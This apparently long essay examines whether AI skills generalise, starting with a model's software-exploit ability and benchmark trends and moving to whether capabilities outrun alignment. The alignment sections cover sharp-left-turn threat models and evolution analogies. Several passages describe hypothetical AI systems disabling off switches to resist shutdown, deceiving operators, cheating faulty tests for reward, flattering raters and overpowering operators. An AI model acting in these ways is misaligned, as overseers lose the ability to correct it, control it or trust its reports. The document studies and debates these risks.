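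Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two exploits. But counts of complete successes exaggerate the change in the underlying skill. In the simulated attack, the average number of steps completed rose by 38%, while complete attacks went from none to three. If an exploit takes ten steps, a big improvement in reliability at each step, from 60% to 93%, raises success on the whole task about eightyfold, from 0.6% to 48%.

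This supports Anthropic's explanation, since better general reliability could be enough to produce the jump. It may also explain why Opus 4.6, as Anthropic described it a month earlier, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Even if both tasks depend on the same skills, the model could be worse at exploits if they require more steps in a row to go right.

### Was it targeted training?

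Soon after the announcement, Beren Millidge, a post-training researcher, suspected that this was the first model Anthropic had trained on security tasks with reinforcement learning at a serious scale. Millidge had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative.

Mythos Preview's scores rose enormously in security, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other areas. Other companies' models were still ahead in some of those other areas. In Millidge's view, a larger pretrained model gets moderately better at everything, whereas a sharp improvement in one skill usually means that a developer collected tasks for that skill and trained on them. This had already happened with competition mathematics and programming.

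Security is also almost ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models can practise on plenty of freely available software, and a program can check whether an attack worked, which is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the systems for training coding agents. It also regularly tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and Millidge suggests it could easily have turned those tests into training tasks.

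The uneven scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because an untrained skill can improve more than the trained one if it starts lower. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics, its conversation score rose by 26 points and its mathematics score by only 8. Opus 4.6 scored close to zero at writing exploits, which left plenty of room to improve. Security is well suited to training, but that shows only that Anthropic could have trained on it.

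Millidge also predicted that openly available models would probably reach a similar level within a year if their developers used similar training. Six months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview's successor on three AISI tests, even though Moonshot had removed security tasks from the model's training. So Millidge was right about the timing but seems to have overestimated how much targeted training mattered.

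Anthropic and Millidge could both be partly right. Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" the model to attack software would still be true if the training had included exercises in defending software, or a few hacking puzzles among thousands of coding tasks. It would also be true if the pretraining data had contained a lot of security material. Any large collection of web pages includes reports of software flaws and discussions of how attackers used them.

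### What outsiders found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

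By this measure, most of the model's security skill continued an existing trend, and only the last seven months' worth needs a special explanation. The trend could have come from general progress in coding or from developers adding a little more security training each year, so it doesn't show whether the skill was a by-product.

Epoch AI also reports that some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. If most of the training between the two versions was reinforcement learning, a large part of the skill came from post-training, as Millidge suspected. But that training could have used ordinary programming tasks.

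Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that those tools had missed.

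### How to settle it

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the share of its reinforcement learning tasks that involved security, what those tasks rewarded, and when in training they appeared. It could also test saved versions of the model from different points in training. If skill at exploits rose alongside skill at ordinary programming, the exploit skill was probably a by-product. A sudden rise when security tasks were introduced would support Millidge's view.

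Better still, Anthropic could repeat the post-training from the same pretrained model, replacing all security tasks with the same amount of other programming work. If the new version wrote nearly as many exploits, it would have gained the skill without being post-trained on it. To test the stronger claim that a model can learn to hack without reading about hacking, Anthropic would also have to filter the pretraining data, which would be expensive.

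### Uneven skills at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the AI agents used by the company's researchers are much better at some kinds of work than at related ones, which suggests that general improvements don't raise every skill together. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October the agents completed without human help an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

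Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

These figures allow a rough comparison between the effects of length and subject. On the shorter tasks, agents failed 1.17 times for every success, and on tasks twice as long they failed 1.86 times. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.6. The odds of failure were about 11 times as high for writing the code that runs models as for watching training runs, and

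1.58^5.3 ≈ 11.3

Changing the kind of task therefore had about the same effect as making a task roughly forty times as long. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of task probably differ in length and OpenAI's figures cover slightly different periods.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found gaps of similar size between whole domains. It uses a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The formula is

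chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes should complete about 35% of tasks that take 200 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons for nine benchmarks and for Tesla's self-driving software. The best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in science questions, competition mathematics and software. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they operated a computer through its screen or a browser. But horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups, which put computer use about two years behind. The self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for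 science, mathematics and software.

Many of these estimates are rough because some benchmarks had no human completion times, so METR had to guess them. Models have also improved greatly since then. By January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The note still reports horizons that differ by orders of magnitude between domains, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the same across all economically valuable work.

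### Training or easy checking?

Models could be better in some domains than others because developers trained them more in those domains, or because answers there are easier to check. These causes are hard to separate, because large-scale reinforcement learning is easier when answers can be checked automatically.

Computer use suggests that being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy for models to learn. A program can check whether an agent has renamed a file or booked the right flight, and METR used benchmarks made up of such tasks, but models still did poorly on them in early 2025. On one of those benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined, so models may have been able to plan the tasks but lacked a narrow skill needed to carry them out. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did poorly on a benchmark that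 gave them the text of each web page.

OpenAI's results also don't fit a simple rule that agents do better at tasks a program can check. A program can test whether code for running models gives the right output and how fast it runs, while deciding that a training run looks unhealthy often takes judgement. Yet agents did much better at monitoring training runs. Perhaps that job is easier, for people as well as models.

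Checking also helps a model while it works, even if checking played no part in its training. A model that can test its own guesses needs less skill at judging them. Carlini and colleagues searched mainly for memory errors, which an existing tool can confirm almost perfectly. All 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in an earlier search turned out to be real. When the security company Palo Alto Networks used several leading models, including Mythos Preview, across its own products, about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The tasks and models differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the checker.

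To separate the two causes, researchers would need a domain that no developer had trained on and that had a good automatic check. If models did well there, easy checking would matter more than training in that domain. Outsiders can't confirm that such a domain exists while companies keep their training data private.

### Why buy training tasks one skill at a time?

Developers' spending on training environments is indirect evidence about how well skills transfer. These environments are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a shopping website, where a model can practise and a program can score the result. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, more than 35 companies have sprung up to sell them. A copied website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT Agent.

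In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, tried to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but made silly mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he suggests that developers choose training environments that resemble the tests they want to do well on. If models also generalise badly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness.

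Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he thinks models resemble the first.

A week later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that companies were paying to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel also quotes Millidge, who thinks the billions of dollars developers spend on expert-written examples show that models still lack "the critical core of learning".

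One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Palo Alto, for example, got fewer false alarms once it had trained the model on the systems it was searching.

Another reply is that developers only need to build a model that is excellent at AI research, which could then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have worked on for decades without success. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. But such a company might still do so, because it needs customers in the meantime and some of them want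 slides.

One reader of the essay replied that AI could speed up ordinary research enough to compress 5 to 15 years of progress into 1 to 3, even if no single model learned like a person. The same reader suggested that practice in enough varied environments might teach a model to handle unfamiliar situations in general, much as pretraining on varied text taught common sense. In that case, buying hundreds of environments would be a way to make skills transfer, not a sign that they don't. Cheng and colleagues found that mixed training usually worked as well as training on the tested domain alone, which gives this suggestion some support.

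The amounts spent are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three hundred copied websites at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company that trains leading models. Even if practice on other sites had already made the model 90% reliable on a new one, the company might still pay $20,000 to reach 95%. The purchases show that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. The billions spent on expert-written examples are better evidence for Patel, because a company has a strong reason to avoid an expense that large.

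### Do people learn more efficiently?

Sutskever claims more broadly that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people for the vision and movement involved, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. Part of this may be an inner sense of how well they are doing, which lets them correct themselves without waiting for a final result.

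Language models train on far more text than a child encounters. A child who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 15 years takes in about 110 million words, or roughly 150 million tokens. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.93 trillion tokens, about 40,000 times as many. This count leaves out what the child sees, touches and experiments with, but the child still knows far fewer facts than the model.

This may not be the right comparison. Evolution may well have provided the memory, language and planning that people need to learn algebra, while a model has to acquire all of these in pretraining. If we treat pretraining as a replacement for evolution as well as childhood, we should instead compare how much new experience a person and a trained model need for an unfamiliar task. Sutskever thinks pretraining has something in common with both but doesn't closely match either.

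Some models are no longer behind on that second comparison. GPT-6 Astra, when it could keep its earlier reasoning, needed about half as many actions as the median successful person to finish levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models learn new things dramatically less efficiently than people, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games. However, the games are short and have fixed rules, while a new employee spends months learning how an organisation works.

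Other results from 2026 weaken the strongest versions of both arguments. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours between March and October, which would be surprising if better test scores had little to do with usefulness. Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof. This shows that a model can contribute to outstanding research in at least one field without first learning as a child does. Neither result shows that models can keep learning on the job, the ability Patel considers most important.

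Patel's essay gives a good example of what to test. A biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a new training system for each one. A human colleague would learn from a few examples and some corrections, and still remember them a month later. Tasks like this are too small for any developer to buy training data for, so they would show what a model can learn without it.

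## Why might capabilities generalise further than alignment, or not?

A model that learns to find software flaws as a by-product of ordinary programming could use the skill to protect people or to rob them, depending on its alignment. Many AI safety researchers expect alignment to generalise less well than capabilities. They think that an AI in situations unlike those it was trained on will still be capable, but will no longer pursue the goals its developers intended.

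Keeping capabilities while losing alignment would be worse than losing both. An AI accountant that loses its skills in an unfamiliar company will produce useless accounts, and someone will probably notice. If it keeps its skills but now aims to make the accounts look good, its errors will be much harder to find.

"Generalise further" can mean working across a wider range of situations, or achieving more generalisation with less effort. Only about 4% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples deal with safety. If those examples made the model behave well in nearly all its work, alignment would have generalised a long way with very little effort. Alignment could still fail in the strangest situations, even if the model's skills kept working there. Pessimists are mostly concerned with the range of situations, while some of the optimists' best evidence is about effort.

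### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the claim that capabilities will generalise further than alignment comes from a 2022 essay by Soares. He expects some team eventually to build an AI that generalises well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. He thinks this AI could threaten the whole world more or less by itself, and that its alignment would prove shallow and fail to keep up as its abilities leapt ahead. His main precedent is human evolution.

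Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that their operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and they answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities start to generalise far beyond the games. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it no longer accepts shutdown, which gets in the way of almost any goal. It also begins to deceive the operators when that is useful.

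The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares thinks an AI's correct answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and admits that most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived. He might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, but he doesn't specify the levels, so it is unclear which achievements, if any, should count against his prediction. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary, stresses that Soares was describing a mechanism, not just observing that abilities have generalised further than alignment so far. Examples of chatbots behaving well or badly neither refute nor confirm that mechanism.

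*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the prediction into three claims. The first is that an AI's abilities generalise to many domains without tuning for each one. The second is that alignment techniques that used to work then fail. The third is that people can't intervene, because they don't notice in time or can't find a fix. Two optional claims, if true, would make the situation more dangerous: that abilities in different domains improve together, and that they do so in a sudden jump.

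A jump is possible even if every underlying skill improves gradually, because a single weak skill can hold back performance in many domains. Suppose that a task requires ten skills, and an AI is 99% reliable at nine of them but only 1% reliable at the tenth. If the tenth improves to 90%, the chance of completing the task goes from

0.99^9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9% to 0.99^9 × 0.90 ≈ 82%

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the missing skill might be an understanding of the AI's own situation, including how its training works. This understanding would also help the AI get around the training.

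### Feedback from the world

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that feedback from the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. If an AI managing a hospital pharmacy believes that a drug keeps for two years when it keeps for one, some patients won't recover as it predicted, and training can then correct the belief. But suppose the AI aims for satisfied patients instead of healthy ones, and the two went together throughout its training. Its predictions could all be right, so they wouldn't reveal the wrong goal.

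One reply is that developers can correct goals too, by rewarding responses that people approve of, and that this feedback changes a model as strongly as a failed prediction does. Yudkowsky answers that approval is an unreliable guide, because people make systematic mistakes and an AI can earn approval by deceiving them.

Random mistakes by raters would do little harm. If raters pressed the wrong button for 5% of answers, a truthful model would still get the most approval. But if they preferred a flattering falsehood to the truth on 5% of questions, a model that always told the truth would get approval 95% of the time, while one that told people what they wanted to hear would get it 100% of the time. More training on the same ratings would then push a model further towards flattery.

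Developers can find some of these mistakes and correct the ratings, but only if they know better than their raters. This gets harder as the AI's work gets more difficult to judge.

### Good reasoning with any goal

Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. The system's goal is a "free parameter" of this well. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, illustrates this because changing its reward leaves the rest of its definition the same. Soares sees no similar well that would draw an AI's goal towards what people want.

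He also expects the slide to damage whatever alignment the AI already has. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for finishing a job and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down first. It expects 0.9 points if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch. The numbers are the same whether the job is curing a disease or counting grains of sand. The developers could award points for shutting down on request, but the AI would then gain by preventing the request if shutdown earned less than finishing the job, or by provoking it if shutdown earned more.

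Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow shutdown without seeking it. He compares the task to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give this answer in training but go back to ordinary arithmetic on unfamiliar problems.

This argument assumes an agent that pursues one goal as efficiently as it can. Quintin Pope, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), doubts that capable AI will be like this. He argues that people and models switch between goals as the situation changes, and that a model which always pursued the same thing would be useless. For example, one language model that was trained too much to sound positive turned every conversation towards a wedding party.

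If an AI's competence comes from thousands of separate skills instead of a general core, it may have no single place that holds a goal. The argument from feedback would still apply, because the AI's habits could include bad ones that failed predictions don't correct.

### What training rewards

Developers rarely know exactly what they are training a model to do. Data contains wrong labels, software has bugs, and models find strategies nobody considered. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) that such mistakes do much more harm to a model's values than to its abilities. Even learning to deceive a supervisor can make a model cleverer. Similarly, a developer who meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia would get a poor weather model, but one that knew more than before.

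Training rewards capabilities more reliably than good values, because acting on good values can lower an AI's score. Bushnaq imagines an AI with humanlike empathy that sometimes pauses during training to ask whether solving endless mathematics problems is the best way to do good. It would lose out to an AI with a stranger goal that concentrated on the mathematics. An AI that shared its developers' values would also pass up some chances to score well.

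Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, 20 of which have a faulty test that accepts only programs that exploit the fault. An honest model can pass at most 980 tasks, while a model willing to cheat can pass all 1,000. Both must program well to score that high, so the other 980 tasks train skill without favouring either model's values. Only the 20 faulty tasks distinguish honesty from cheating, and they all reward cheating.

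But training doesn't improve general ability as reliably as this argument suggests. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to imitate mathematics solutions made it worse at most other tests. Developers also train models specifically to behave well, which may outweigh the effect of a few bad tasks. Still, developers can easily see a drop in a programming score and undo the change that caused it, whereas a change in values may not affect any score.

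### Errors that correct themselves

Bushnaq also argues that a capable AI will repair flaws in its skills but not in its values. In his example, a model has learned from its training problems that answers to logarithm questions nearly always begin with 2. This could happen if most of the problems asked for the base-10 logarithms of three-digit numbers, which run from 2 to just under 3. When the model later needs the logarithm of 5,000, it might write 2.7 instead of 3.7. But 2.7 is the logarithm of about 500, so its next steps would use a number ten times too small. If it was calculating how a suspension bridge behaves in a storm, the results would make no sense. The model could then trace the error and stop assuming that the answers begin with 2.

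Suppose some of the training meant to teach kindness rewarded flattery, and the model came to value seeming kind and making people depend on it. The model may notice that it has these values, but it won't discover from a failed calculation that they are a mistake. It can judge them only by its other values, so it might give up the flattery, give up the kindness, or combine the two into something new.

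An AI could also want to have the values its developers intended, in which case it would treat any mismatch as an error and ask for help. Bushnaq accepts this but points out that developers would first have to instil that wish precisely enough for it to override the AI's other desires. If a rough version were enough, an AI with slightly wrong values would help its developers fix them, so alignment would also tend to correct itself. If the wish had to be almost perfect from the start, developers would have one more thing to get right.

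The contrast between skills and values also depends on how quickly mistakes show up. An error in a bridge calculation shows up within minutes, but if an AI misjudges which startups will succeed, the mistake may take years to appear. In domains like that, flaws in skill could last as long as flaws in values.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities, because judging outcomes is easier than producing them. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, young children know what they want long before they can get it, and most people can tell whether a hypothetical future would be good, though very few could bring it about.

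The reward models that developers use to score responses offer some evidence for this, because they are often small and take little compute to train. One common design adds a single layer to an existing language model. If that model represents a response as 4,096 numbers, the new layer needs only about 4,096 weights, which is less than a millionth of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. Such a small addition can work only if the language model has already learned most of what distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Millidge's explanation is that people love to discuss their values, so models learn them from pretraining data with almost no extra training.

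An AI can also be cautious about values more easily than about methods. If it isn't sure whether an outcome is good, it can assume that the outcome is bad and avoid it, but if it isn't sure how to build a bridge, assuming that every method will fail won't help it build one.

However, Millidge acknowledges that a powerful model might find and exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Suppose that one possible response in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest score by mistake. A model that produces a single response will almost never hit on one of these. If it considers 100,000 responses and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that they include at least one harmful response of this kind is

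1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail against an AI that searches hard enough.

Outcomes are also much easier to judge than plans, because judging a plan can require much of the ability needed to make one. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a 2023 debate with Pope, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira imagines an AI that asks a person to approve a DNA sequence. The sequence seems harmless, the person approves it, and two days later everybody is dead. Anyone could see that this outcome is bad, but predicting it from the sequence takes great skill in biology.

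### Does new skill bring its own supervision?

Pope replies that an AI couldn't become that good at biology without data that separates successful attempts from failures, and that people could use the same data to supervise it. Programs became superhuman at Go because the rules determine who has won, and at predicting protein structures because scientists had collected a huge amount of data on them. Where people can't tell good work from bad, training can't reward the good work, so an AI's abilities shouldn't far exceed what people can judge.

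On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a factory built from molecules. Nobody knows which 20 proteins to make first, but everyone knows that the finished factory shouldn't take people apart. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people have learned general methods of doing science, which help them in every field. Pope agreed that AI will eventually learn from data better than people do, but said it will still need data from the field in question.

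Some evidence supports Pope. Given a few examples, the language model talkie, trained on text from before 1931, could write only the simplest programs. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement at hacking when Moonshot removed security tasks from its post-training, although it had probably learned about hacking in pretraining.

A more serious weakness is that data about what works may contain nothing about what is acceptable. A program can check whether an attack on software succeeded, and a model could become an expert hacker by training on those checks alone. It couldn't learn from them whether the software's owner had agreed to the attack.

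In the debate with Shapira, Pope compares today's alignment methods to the suspension of a 1960s car. That suspension wouldn't suit a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to improve it as cars get faster. The comparison works only if AI improves gradually enough for developers to test each new method on a slightly weaker system first, which they couldn't do in a sharp left turn.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

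Millidge's and Pope's examples mostly show that a model can know what people want. Soares doesn't find that reassuring, and a swindler also understands what a victim wants. A model that correctly says a molecular factory shouldn't take people apart might still not act on that answer if it ran the factory.

The best reply to the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment is that learning what people want should take far more data than learning to act on it. If a model already represents what people want accurately, training only has to connect that representation to the model's behaviour. Developers do need far less data to make a model helpful than to teach it language and facts.

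A model can have the right internal mechanism for a task and fail to use it, as de Varda and colleagues found when they gave models arithmetic problems written in words. Similarly, a model might apply its concept of human wishes in ordinary conversations but not when it manages a supply chain.

Good behaviour in training can't show whether the connection exists. One model might want to help people. Another might want to calculate digits of pi, and help people only because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. Both would give the same helpful answers, so both would earn the same reward.

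*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal Anthropic document, describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. According to the essay, people could still understand what models did at the time by reviewing it directly. The good record of those models is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave beyond human oversight.

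### The 2025 book and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimistic case to a general audience. They stress that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the preferences a system ends up with. They expect training to produce strange preferences that happened to go with rewarded behaviour, and they expect a superintelligent AI to satisfy those preferences in ways that humanity would not survive.

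One reply is that training doesn't pick a goal at random from all those that fit. Neural networks favour simple solutions, and wanting to help may be simpler than having a hidden goal and pretending to help. Suppose that each hidden goal takes 10 more bits to describe than the wish to help. Under Solomonoff's rule, in which every extra bit halves an explanation's weight, each hidden goal has 1/1,024 of the weight of the wish to help. But if there are 1,000 such goals, their combined weight is

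1,000 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.98

so a hidden goal of some kind is almost as likely as the wish to help. With 20 extra bits each, the combined weight would be only about 0.001. Nobody knows the real numbers, so this reply weakens the book's argument without refuting it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still be safe if it followed instructions in the situations that matter, just as a person with very odd tastes can still refuse to rob a bank. Carlsmith wants developers to have enough control over an AI's motives and options to use its work, which is a much lower standard than giving it perfect values. But the AI's restraint would still have to generalise. Yudkowsky points out that some opportunities to misbehave, such as a real chance to overpower its operators, may not appear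 until failure would be catastrophic.

### How much the AI learns on its own

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of AI. Optimists tend to picture an AI that works closely with people. When a discovery opens up new options, people can give feedback on them, and the AI can ask if it is unsure. Pessimists picture an AI that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them by itself. Its discoveries give it options that nobody considered during training, so it creates its own distribution shift. It can still find out what is true, but it can't learn from experiments which options are good.

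The amount of supervision could matter a lot. Suppose that each discovery has a 1% chance of leading the AI to do something that its developers would reject. If they review every discovery, they have a chance to correct each problem as it arises. If they check only after 100 discoveries, the chance that something has already gone wrong is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

and later discoveries may have built on the mistake.

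Byrnes doesn't expect close supervision to last. He thinks AI tools that rely on people for judgement might make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but that a tenfold improvement would require AI that can make progress alone. OpenAI's researchers already let agents work alone on some tasks that would take a person several hours.

An AI might instead apply its inventiveness only to its technical task, rather than to reinterpreting its own goals. Byrnes thinks this approach is neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also find the AI's idea of what they want and make it the AI's explicit goal. He is more doubtful about this second approach, because the goal would have to stay intact through endless rounds of new ideas with no later corrections.

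Even lasting obedience might not be enough. Governments often fund research on dangerous viruses, and Byrnes thinks the risks far exceed the benefits. An obedient AI would help with this research. To try to talk governments out of it, an AI would need good judgement of its own, which it couldn't get by copying their preferences. This limits how reassuring Millidge's argument can be, since a model that learns human values from human data also learns human mistakes. Byrnes mentions the option of giving AI humanlike social instincts and accepting whatever it comes to want, much as people entrust the future to the next generation.

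One reader replied to Byrnes that developers can give AI very detailed guidance, including court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions. The reader also expected progress to be gradual, and argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should mostly work on the next. Byrnes answered that he was worried about AI that keeps extending its own knowledge without developers providing new data or training runs. He thought experience with models that can't do this won't show whether their alignment would survive it.

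## Does human evolution show abilities outrunning goals?

Soares and Yudkowsky offer human evolution as their main precedent for a sharp left turn. They compare natural selection to training and humans to the trained system. The training objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries about a quarter of an aunt's, so helping a sister raise two extra daughters counts as much as having one extra child.

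According to the analogy, human abilities generalised far beyond the environment in which they evolved, but human goals did not generalise as well. Natural selection shaped human brains on the savannah, yet people with much the same brains reached the Moon. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Soares's point that this didn't take many generations of selection against the worst rocket engineers. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both habits spread their genes. People now understand genetic fitness well enough to pursue it deliberately, but they use condoms to have sex without conceiving.

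Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. The leap in human ability might have had a cause that AI training lacks, or human goals might have stayed closer to what selection favoured than the analogy implies.

### Where the leap in ability came from

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes the leap to culture. He argues that in other species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Once humans could pass on even a little of what they had learned, knowledge could build up at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

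Pope estimates the difference by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update in that time. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This figure is only illustrative, because a change in one brain and a change in a species' genes can't be counted in the same unit.

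On this account, human brains improved gradually, and ability jumped because a bottleneck disappeared. AI training has no comparable bottleneck, since developers already put most of their computing power into one large model that keeps what it learns. To repeat the human leap, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one about a billion times as much optimising power, and leave it unsupervised, which Pope considers obviously reckless.

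One reply is that other species can pass on more of what they learn than this argument assumes. Young animals of many species learn by imitating their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If these species passed on some learning without a leap in ability, something else may have caused the human leap, such as fire or symbolic language. In that case we don't understand the cause well enough to say that AI training lacks it. Pope could answer that imitation copies an action without the reason for it, so it gives the next generation little to improve on.

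Steven Byrnes replies differently. He agrees that language models take in ideas at something like the human rate, but argues that progress also requires picking out the good ideas and building on them. Humans have had roughly the same brains for 100,000 years, and in that time they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone outside the species giving them bigger brains or new training data. Language models, by contrast, have improved because people keep supplying larger networks, more data and better training methods. Byrnes expects a leap when an AI can take in, select and build on ideas by itself. Pope's account leaves out the bottleneck of selecting and building on ideas.

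Pope and Byrnes disagree about how far a learner can get in a new field without new evidence from it. Pope expects AI to need fresh data from each field, which would limit how suddenly its abilities could broaden. Byrnes thinks judgement matters more, because a learner with good judgement can tell which experiments are worth doing and can often find answers in data that other people published and analysed badly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and that the Lean community certified in November 2026, needed no new observations. But Lean could check every step, so the result isn't evidence about fields that lack such a checker.

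Pope accepts that progress could be very fast if AI speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data. He considers the second riskier because data shapes a model's values more than the model's design does. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic clash in any of the 88 pairs. Researchers could test this by picking a pair at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

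### Do people pursue genetic fitness?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that uses calculation to do a better job of finding safe places with plenty of food. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects that you would too. Byrnes adds that people who explicitly wanted to maximise their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

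Soares thinks this much should be uncontroversial. He separates it from the more debatable claim that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only the way people value genetic fitness. He doesn't regard the fact that many people want and love children as a counterexample, because you would probably go on loving your children if they somehow replaced their genes with silicon. Loving your children and passing on your genes usually go together now, but technology could separate them.

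Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that the species is what counts. Measured by copies of its genes, humanity has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. There are about 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees, so

8,000,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 27,000

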